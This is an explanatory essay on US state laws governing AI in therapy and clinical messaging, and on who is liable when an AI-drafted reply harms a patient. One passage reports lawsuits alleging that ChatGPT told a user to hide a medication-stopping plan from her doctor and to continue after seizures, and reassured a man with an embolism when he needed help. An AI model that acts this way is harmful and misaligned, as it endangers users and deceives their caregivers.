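The client must be told in writing that the therapist will use AI and for what specific purpose, and must then consent in writing. Clients can withdraw their consent later. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI doesn't count as consent, and neither does closing a pop-up or an agreement obtained by deception.

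Under the Illinois law, therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate recommendations and treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. A separate clause bars anyone, including a company, from offering therapy to the public through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy.

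The department can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

The Act exempts religious counseling that is explicitly faith-based, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. It defines peer support as encouragement and guidance, without clinical intervention, from people who have lived with mental illness or recovered from substance use. Koko's volunteers would probably qualify, so Koko could likely run its GPT-3 test again in Illinois. Neither state's law would cover the Vanderbilt condolence email.

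The most surprising exclusion is that of physicians. The definition of a licensed professional covers psychologists, social workers, counselors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists, psychiatric nurses and any other professional whom the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician". The limits on AI apply to licensed professionals, so they do not cover psychiatrists. Taken literally, the definition would also mean that psychiatrists may not offer therapy, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

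### One message under both laws

Suppose a woman writes to her clinic that she has barely slept since her brother's funeral, cries on the bus, and can't see the point of coming to her sessions any more. The clinic's software drafts a reply that offers condolences, tells her that grief often feels like this, suggests a regular bedtime, and ends with "I look forward to seeing you in two weeks." A professional reads the draft and sends it unchanged.

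California's AB 3030 applies to the reply if the woman wrote to a covered clinic, because the reply concerns her health. It needs no notice, because a licensed professional read and reviewed it. She has no way of knowing that a model wrote the sympathetic words, or that her professional took a few seconds to approve telling her she can wait two weeks. If the clinic had sent the draft automatically, she would have seen a notice at the top and a way to reach a person, which she might have used.

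In Illinois, the answer depends on who sent the reply. A clinical social worker's reply is therapeutic communication, because it offers empathy in response to emotional distress. The Act lets her use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, and its definitions of both exclude therapeutic communication. On this reading, she broke the law by using the AI draft, however carefully she checked it.

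The Act can also be read more leniently, since it bans AI from interacting "directly" with clients, and here the social worker stood in between. It would also be odd to let her approve a whole treatment plan from a model but not a sentence of condolence. *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, supports this reading by describing the limits as applying to AI used "without the involvement of a licensed professional". But the Act's text applies the limits to what licensed professionals themselves do with AI, so the strict reading fits better. With a $10,000 penalty at stake, a cautious therapist would follow it.

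If the woman's psychiatrist had sent the same reply, the Act's limits would not apply. The Act also would not require the psychiatrist to tell her about the AI, because its consent rule covers only recorded or transcribed sessions and binds only licensed professionals.

| Who sends the reply after reading it | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Allowed, no notice | Outside the Act's limits on AI |
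| Clinical social worker | Allowed, no notice | Probably prohibited |
| Nobody (the software sends it) | Allowed, with a notice and contact instructions | Prohibited if it amounts to therapy |

California requires the organization to disclose its use of AI in a message unless a licensed person has read it. That person still has the ordinary professional duty to give sound advice. Illinois requires the therapist to keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use" even when AI only handles her paperwork.

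Illinois can fine companies that offer AI therapy to the public, but a company that sells drafting software to therapists is not itself offering therapy. Neither law holds the vendor or the person who wrote the prompt responsible for what a draft contains. FPF suggests that AB 3030 may indirectly oblige developers to build compliance features, such as the notice. These would help a clinic label drafts but would not improve what the drafts say. A therapist whose employer chose the tool and set its instructions could still carry full responsibility for the output, which is close to the definition of a moral crumple zone.

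### Is it better to draw a line?

The advantage of the Illinois approach is that it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Therapists aren't allowed to request drafts, so a tired one can't approve a bad draft without noticing. When a therapist writes that he is sorry about a client's dog, she can also assume he found the words himself, which no amount of review would assure her. The relationship is a large part of what clients come to therapy for, so the case for protecting it is stronger than it is for a question about a prescription refill.

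The line falls in some awkward places. A therapist can have AI write a message moving Thursday's session to Friday, but if the AI adds a kind word about the terrible week the client has just described, the message may become therapeutic communication. That may be a good result, since the therapist can write the kind word herself.

The ban on detecting emotions or mental states is harder to defend. Read literally, it stops a therapist from using software that scans incoming messages and moves one from a suicidal client to the top of the list. Such software would tell the therapist whose message to read first, which is where the Boston drafts were weakest, without talking to the client or replacing her judgment. A better clause would have banned acting on the software's guess without a human decision.

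The Illinois Act may also reduce access to support. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* (2026), from Senator Steve Padilla's office, argues for a similar law but acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. For someone on a six-month waiting list, the alternative to an AI therapist may be a general chatbot or nothing. *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, reports that the Ash therapy app blocked users in Illinois until the compliance rules became clearer. Those users can still open ChatGPT, which may be no safer for them but does not advertise itself as therapy. The Act therefore restricts products marketed as therapy more than general chatbots that people use for the same purpose.

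The department's announcement also lists protecting the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers as a benefit of the Act. This is a reason to examine the patient-safety argument on its own merits, especially since the restrictions don't apply to physicians, but it doesn't make the Act wrong.

California's disclosure rule puts very little burden on providers, but it also prevents very little. It would make most sense where AI drafts are easy to review well, such as replies about normal test results. A state could reasonably combine the two approaches by restricting AI in therapy and requiring an honest notice for all other uses. The notice would have to cover AI drafts that a professional has reviewed, as the earlier version of AB 3030 would have done.

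### Enforcement, and the California bill that failed

Enforcement in Illinois starts with public complaints, according to Particle.news. This is a weakness, because clients can't complain about AI use they haven't noticed. Declan and Hope found out only because their therapists made mistakes.

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) reports "a few" complaints in the past year about AI in therapy. One therapist had used AI to write notes although the client had declined it, another had accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and a third had used AI to guide a session as it happened, much as Declan's therapist did.

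The board wrote this about SB 903, a bill by Senator Steve Padilla that borrowed the Illinois Act's name and most of its structure. In an earlier release from his office, Padilla said that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 and the Senate passed it 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026.

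The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), differed from the Illinois Act in ways that matter for the grieving woman's reply. Its definition of psychotherapeutic communication left out the line about empathy and reassurance. The bill let AI produce recommendations, assessments and diagnoses if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them, so the social worker's use of the draft would probably have been legal. It also covered psychiatrists. Padilla's bill kept the Illinois ban on AI therapists but relied on review, as AB 3030 does, to govern professionals' use of AI.

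The bill's best idea was to require employers to make sure that the deployment of any tool they required or authorized complied with the law. A therapist would not have faced discipline for a violation that resulted solely from a feature she couldn't control in a tool her employer made her use. Neither AB 3030 nor the Illinois Act does this. The board worried in August that nobody had clear jurisdiction over employers, or over a chatbot that offers therapy without claiming a particular license. The final text left unclear cases to the director of the state's consumer affairs department.

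The board also expected the bill to increase complaints about its licensees by about 5 percent, or 150 a year, and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them. At that scale, enforcement would have reached few cases beyond the flagrant ones.

### Other states

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 2026, though the rules it calls bans are quite different. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), compiled for an app maker from the laws available on official sites in late October, omits Colorado and Maine and includes Utah, which permits the chatbots under conditions.

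| State | In force | Main rule | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell users' health information | Up to $2,500 |
| Nevada | July 2025 | AI may not claim to be a therapist or doctor, and clinicians may not use it in direct care | Up to $15,000 |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, with limits on their use of AI | Up to $10,000 |
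| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Close copy of the Illinois Act | No set amount |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Nobody may advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

Vermont passed its own version in June 2026. Tennessee's law would not affect the social worker's reply, because she advertised nothing. Nevada's law might affect it, depending on what counts as direct care.

California has added other AI laws alongside AB 3030. AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from using terms or phrases that imply a licensed human is giving the advice, and each use is a separate violation. A clinic that sends AI drafts in a doctor's voice without anyone reading them might break both AB 489 and AB 3030. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets harmed children or their parents sue (WilmerHale,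 *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Neither law changes AB 3030's exemption for reviewed messages.

Pennsylvania sued the role-playing site Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that posed as licensed doctors. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that chatbots on five other sites also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. States have found it easiest to agree on cases like these, where no professional is involved.

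### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress had passed no law on AI therapy by late October 2026, according to Moen, but several proposals would limit what states can do. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were trying again to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Donald Trump then warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later, Illinois and other states were increasingly regulating it, according to Levy (2026) in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

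Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would override some state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft targets state laws related to AI development. AB 3030 and the Illinois Act regulate how clinics and therapists use finished products, so a draft limited to development laws would probably not override them.

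A Senate draft from September could matter more. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. Whether it would override rules for hospitals and therapists would depend on the final wording. Later that month, executives of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed an approach that favors self-regulation.

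If Congress overrode state AI laws, states could still rely on their licensing boards, which judged how therapists treat clients long before there were AI laws. A board could discipline a therapist for sending a client consolation she had barely read, under a rule with no reference to AI.

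## Who is liable when an AI-drafted reply harms a patient

Licensing boards can discipline professionals but don't compensate patients, so an injured patient in the United States usually has to sue. If the harmful advice began as an AI draft, there are at least four possible defendants: the clinician who sent it, the hospital, the company that sells the record system, and the developer of the language model.

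In another version of the example, the chemotherapy patient with a fever writes late on a Thursday afternoon. The AI draft opens with sympathy for her hard month, recommends rest and fluids, and asks her to call if the fever lasts until Saturday. Her oncologist, who has thirty messages left, spends 20 seconds on the draft, adds "Hang in there" and sends it.

She does what he tells her. On Saturday an ambulance takes her to the emergency department with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She goes home three weeks later with permanent kidney damage. The rules on who pays are mostly state law, so the details vary by state.

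### The oncologist

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The patient has to prove that the oncologist owed her a duty of care, that he fell short of the standard of care, that this injured her, and that she suffered a loss as a result. He owed her that duty because she was his patient. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same circumstances, and juries usually learn it from expert witnesses. Here an expert would testify that a fever during chemotherapy needs attention the same day.

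The standard of care applies to the advice, whoever wrote it. The oncologist sent the reply under his own name, so blaming the software would be about as weak a defense as blaming a secretary who had typed the wrong dose.

The doctor's best defense is that other doctors miss such things too. In a simulation published in *Digital Medicine*, all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error from the AI's draft, according to Medical Economics. If almost every doctor overlooks mistakes in drafts, overlooking one looks like normal practice, which carries a lot of weight in malpractice law. But the patient's expert would focus on what oncologists tell a feverish chemotherapy patient, and very few tell her to wait two days. A long queue of messages doesn't excuse the doctor either, though it may help the patient's case against the hospital.

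Causation is often harder to prove. The patient must ordinarily show that better care would more likely than not have prevented her injury. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients like her suffer lasting kidney damage when treatment starts on Saturday, and 10 of every 100 when it starts on Thursday night. Prompt treatment would have spared 20 of the 30, so there is a 67 percent chance that the delay caused her damage, and she can win.

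If instead 20 of every 100 patients suffer the damage even with prompt treatment, the chance that waiting caused hers falls to 10 ÷ 30, or 33 percent. Under the ordinary rule she gets nothing, even though waiting raised her risk by half. Some states do compensate patients for the lost chance of a better outcome.

The jury's view of the oncologist may also depend on what the AI advised. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated trials of radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9 percent of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7 percent in the lung cancer case. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Learning the AI's error rate also made them more lenient.

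The oncologist agreed with the draft. If jurors think about messages as they think about scans, he would do better in court than a colleague who gave the same bad advice after deleting a draft that told the patient to come in. That would reward doctors for agreeing with the AI, whether or not it was right. However, the jurors in these experiments judged radiologists who had looked at the scan and got it wrong. They might be angrier with a doctor who barely read the message, and the log would record how long he spent on it.

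### What licensing and medical bodies expect

The oncologist also has to answer to his state's medical board. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license American doctors, and delegates from its 70 member boards adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* at their annual meeting (FSMB, 2024). The federation holds physicians responsible for how they use AI and expects those who follow the AI's advice to be able to give a reason. The oncologist would fail that test even if the patient had recovered, because he never decided that she could wait.

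The report is nonbinding, as JD Supra points out, but the boards that wrote it can discipline physicians. The Medical Board of California notes that the report also recommends requiring doctors to be open about their use of AI. That goes further than California's disclosure law, which exempts reviewed messages. According to CLEAR's *FSMB recommendations on use of AI in clinical care*, the federation wants to require doctors to take courses on AI and offers guidance on liability to health systems and developers as well.

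The World Medical Association (WMA) also wants physicians to keep ultimate clinical responsibility and to make the final decision when they use AI. In September 2026, the American College of Physicians named three ethical guideposts, which ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026) lists as relationality, self-governance and competence. Sending a draft the doctor hasn't read most obviously neglects relationality, because the patient thought her doctor had considered her case.

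Under the Montgomery ruling, British doctors must also tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* discusses this duty because language models don't always mention treatment options or risks. A British patient in the same position could argue that the reply presented rest at home as her only option, when she could have gone to hospital that evening. But the court might treat the message as a mistake about urgency and decide the case as ordinary negligence.

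### The hospital

If the oncologist is an employee and the patient proves he was negligent, the hospital normally has to pay, even if its managers did nothing wrong. But many American doctors work for a separate practice or as independent contractors, and if he is one of them, the hospital can argue that he was not its employee. Some states let her recover from the hospital anyway if it presented him to her as its own doctor.

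She can also sue the hospital for its own conduct, because hospitals must take reasonable care in choosing equipment, training people to use it and checking how it performs. The Boston simulation had already shown that drafts misjudge urgency, so her lawyer could ask whether anyone tested this tool on urgent messages. The lawyer could also ask whether the software could have withheld drafts when chemotherapy patients mentioned a fever, who told the model to sound optimistic, and whether managers gave the oncologist more patients on the assumption that drafts would save him time.

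*Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a training presentation from NSO, an insurance program for nurses, raises similar questions about a fictional hospital. Mr. Park, a surgical patient with unusual baseline vital signs, develops sepsis, and his nurse notices too late for treatment to save him. The presentation asks whether the hospital should have told nurses to use its AI monitoring tool only as a supplement to their usual screening, and what it had told them about the tool's performance. A hospital that never told its oncologists that AI drafts can understate urgency would struggle with the second question.

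Liability is hard to establish in practice because nobody has settled what adequate monitoring of a drafting tool involves, so each side can hire an expert with a different answer. Many states also keep a hospital's internal quality reviews out of court to encourage frank discussion, and those reviews may contain the best evidence.

Monitoring AI drafts carries a legal risk. A hospital that ran an automatic error checker like Stanford's might learn that its drafts sometimes fail to warn patients to come in. If it then did nothing, a harmed patient would have a strong case. A hospital that never checked would have no such record. Courts should therefore treat the failure to check as negligence in itself, because otherwise hospitals would be legally safest knowing as little as possible.

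### The record-system vendor and the model developer

Product liability allows an injured person to sue the maker of a defective product, sometimes without proving that the maker was careless. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or the lack of an adequate warning. The AI drafting tool had no manufacturing error in this case, since the model wrote the kind of text it produces every day.

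For a design claim, the patient usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented her injury. A good candidate is a version that detects a possible emergency, writes no draft and sends the message straight to a nurse. The vendor would reply that such a filter misses some emergencies and raises many false alarms, and that a doctor was supposed to read every draft.

A claim that the vendor failed to warn the patient is weaker. The vendor will have told the hospital that clinicians must check the drafts. For drugs and medical devices, American courts often accept a warning to the doctor in place of one to the patient, reasoning that the doctor is trained to weigh it and decides what reaches the patient.

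Before any of this, she may have to persuade the court that the software is a product at all, because American courts have often treated software as a service or as information. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, says that patients may also be unable to find out how a system works internally, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused the outcome, and that the defendants may blame one another.

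The developer of the language model is even harder to hold liable. It supplied a general-purpose model, while the vendor and the hospital wrote the instructions that produced the soothing reply. The developer may have retired that version before a trial, and a model can answer the same message differently each time, so nobody may be able to reproduce the mistake.

Contracts then determine who pays. Silverboard, a lawyer interviewed by Medical Economics (2026), says many vendor contracts require a physician to sign off and include broad disclaimers of liability. Silverboard doubts that an AI program alone would ever be responsible for an injury, since the law requires the provider to approve its recommendation.

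The patient never signed the vendor's contract, so its disclaimers don't necessarily bind her. But the hospital did sign, and it may have agreed to cover the vendor's losses, which is called an indemnity. Suppose a jury awards her $1 million and assigns half of the fault to the oncologist, 30 percent to the hospital and 20 percent to the vendor. Without an indemnity, the vendor pays $200,000. With one, the hospital pays that $200,000 as well as its own $300,000. If the hospital employs the oncologist, it probably covers his $500,000 too.

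The patient receives the same million with or without an indemnification clause, but the clause removes a financial reason for the vendor to add an emergency filter, which it could do for every hospital at once. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's framework for AI liability, published in October 2026, targets these clauses.

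AI tools that draft messages to patients may well fall outside the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration, which covers only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. That definition excludes some of the AI used in health care.

The product claim will be easier for European patients. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, expressly counts software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, which addresses two of Cohen's obstacles.

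### What courts have decided so far

No published ruling or settlement appears to concern an AI draft that a clinician signed and sent to a patient. *Evidence Synthesis* found no established malpractice liability for harm from health information written by language models. A physician's essay on KevinMD (2026) predicts that the law will settle the matter only after a patient is harmed.

The closest precedent, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, involves older software. Justice Mendheim of the Alabama Supreme Court considered the appeal of Alicia Sampson, who had sued over the death of her husband, Joshua. In August 2015, he had visited a clinic that used HeartWise's screening program. The program labeled each test normal or abnormal by fixed protocols, and the report went to both the physician and the patient. In testimony quoted by FindLaw, a HeartWise witness said that no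 independent doctor reviewed the data first, and that the company did not exercise "any sort of clinical judgment for their patients".

Bettelheim (2026) explains in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer of the Alabama software escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor of drafting software would rely on the same argument. The patient could answer that a label such as "normal" is a finding for a doctor to interpret, whereas "call if the fever lasts until Saturday" is finished advice, addressed to her in the doctor's voice. The draft leaves the doctor much less to decide than the Alabama software did.

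Patients have begun to sue OpenAI directly over ChatGPT. According to Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice*, ChatGPT told a man with an embolism, a blocked blood vessel, that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail" instead of telling him to get help. In another suit, the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan for stopping her epilepsy medication, told her to hide the plan from her doctor, and told her to continue even after she had seizures, according to *אל תספרי לרופא* (גואטה, 2026), a Hebrew report on the Israeli news site ynet. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognizing urgent situations.

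These cases may show how courts treat a model's advice, but they involve no doctor, so OpenAI can't point to a professional who approved the words. Every company in the oncologist's case can point to his approval, which makes his signature valuable to them for reasons that have little to do with the patient's safety.

### The moral crumple zone

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology by taking the blame when something goes wrong. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which blame concentrated on the operators and pilots although the design of their controls had contributed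 to the accidents.

There is some evidence that people assign blame this way in medicine. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted in Bettelheim's article on mock juries wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. They noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

The oncologist fits the description only partly. The Air France pilots had a few minutes to make sense of confusing instruments in the dark. The oncologist had a short text in plain English on a subject in which he is an expert. He could start again by pressing a button, and he didn't have to send the reply right away. He controlled the message, so it seems fair to blame him for it.

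The doctor did not control the model, the prompt, the number of messages or the decision to show finished replies to tired people. Suppose the hospital's doctors use 20,000 drafts a month, one in 1,000 understates an emergency, and doctors catch nine in ten of those. Of the 20 dangerous drafts, two are sent. The hospital can predict that two patients will be endangered every month, although each case will look like one doctor's carelessness. Disciplining those two doctors would leave the next month's number about the same.

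The crumple zone idea therefore does little to excuse the oncologist, but it accurately describes what happens if the inquiry stops with him. An AMA issue brief, summarized in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), similarly argues that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when they can't control much of the technology's development and deployment.

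### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised almost the opposite worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns can behave in ways its makers did not program and its operators can't predict. Matthias concluded that in some cases nobody has enough control to deserve the blame, though people still want to blame someone.

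The first half of this argument applies to the case, since no engineer wrote the sentence about Saturday and nobody could have predicted it word for word. But the draft had no effect until the oncologist had the chance to read it, so he didn't need to predict the model's output.

The companies and the hospital couldn't foresee the exact sentence, but they could foresee the type of mistake, which researchers had described in print. Courts generally ask whether a party could have foreseen the kind of harm and seldom require it to have foreseen the exact words. The hospital could have filtered out such messages and the vendor could have built the filter, so each had enough control to share the blame. The gap in responsibility looks wider when the software sends a reply automatically, but the clinic still chose to let it send messages about symptoms.

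So there are enough responsible people here, perhaps too many, and as Cohen warns, each can tell the patient that another is responsible. The one real gap is that possibly no one can explain to her why the model drafted a reply saying she could wait, since it may be wrong to describe the model as thinking.

### Should the person who signs answer in full?

Many doctors and lawyers would consider this too complicated. Curtis, a panelist in an AMA discussion reported by Medical Economics, said that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". To the patient, a signature means that someone qualified has judged the advice, and it would mean little if the signer could later disclaim part of the responsibility.

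The practical case for this view is also strong. The patient knows her doctor's name and has probably never heard of the companies behind the draft. Holding him fully responsible gives him a reason to read the draft carefully. He already answers for letters that a resident or secretary prepares for him. He could also have written eight words himself: "Go to the emergency department now for antibiotics."

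Holding the signing doctor fully responsible assumes that more reading would solve the problem. That would work if a careful doctor with a normal workload caught nearly every dangerous draft, but the *Digital Medicine* simulation suggests that most doctors miss some. Beyond a certain point, blaming doctors more mostly leads to defensive medicine, such as replies that send everyone with a mild cold to the emergency department, and it gives the people who can change the tool no reason to do so.

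But answering to the patient and paying for the harm don't have to go together. The oncologist can tell her that the message was his and was wrong, without adding that the vendor was 20 percent to blame. His insurer, the hospital and the vendor can split the payment afterward. Some states already allow something close to this by letting a patient collect her whole award from one defendant, who then has to recover the others' shares.

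### Proposals to share liability

In earlier comments on the White House's AI plan, the AMA asked for AI liability to be divided appropriately and for limits on physicians' liability. In November 2026 it was more specific, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. If an organization requires the use of a particular AI product, the AMA wants that organization or the vendor to be responsible for harmful errors.

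This policy would not clearly protect the oncologist, because his hospital's drafts were optional and their intended use included reading them properly. It better fits two examples Bettelheim gives, one where software misjudges how sick a patient is without the attending doctor knowing, and one where the doctor can't verify the information the AI used.

A shield for doctors could also hurt patients if the law offered them nothing in return. A malpractice claim is the easiest of the patient's four claims to prove. If a law removed it and left her to sue a vendor with a contract like HeartWise's, she might get nothing. The AMA represents doctors, who have an obvious interest in a shield. A fair law would pair any shield with an easier claim against the companies, like the one in the new European directive, or with a fund that pays patients first. Compulsory insurance would help ensure that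 a small vendor could pay. A policy from the standing committee of European doctors in Brussels (CPME, 2024) also encourages insurance for AI.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, because hospitals can't see inside them. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is urging the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts increasingly hold the companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible, and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

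When an AI-drafted reply harms a patient, the hospital is probably the best party to pay compensation first. It chose the tool, sets or helps set the prompt, decides how many messages each doctor gets, and holds the logs. Unlike the patient or the doctor, it can also bargain with the vendor. Having to pay for every harmful draft would give it a reason to add an emergency filter and to refuse contracts that free the vendor from liability. The doctor would still face the licensing board if he had been careless.

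### What money doesn't settle

A settlement could pay for the patient's dialysis without giving her an explanation. Settlement terms are often confidential and include no admission of fault. She may still want to know why her doctor told her to wait, and whether he had thought about her at all.

A truthful answer would be uncomfortable because the clinician would have to tell the patient that software wrote most of the reply, that he spent 20 seconds on it, and that he didn't ask himself how soon she needed to be seen. "The system generated an incorrect recommendation" would also be accurate, but it leaves out everything he did. For her to accept an apology as his own, it has to address his part, in words he chose himself. If the hospital let the same tool draft the apology, it would repeat the offense, and she would have good reason to check whether it had.

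Lawyers often advise doctors to say little after an injury, in case their words are used against them. Most American states now keep expressions of sympathy out of malpractice trials, but many do not protect admissions of fault. In those states, a doctor can safely say "I'm so sorry this happened to you", which is also how the software would begin. But the admission she needs to make, "I should have told you to come in", could be used as evidence against her.

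Legislatures could extend the protection to admissions of fault. A hospital that expects to pay anyway loses little by letting its doctors speak. The hospital also owes her an explanation that the oncologist can't give, because only its managers can tell her whether they knew that drafts understated emergencies and how the hospital now handles messages from chemotherapy patients with a fever.
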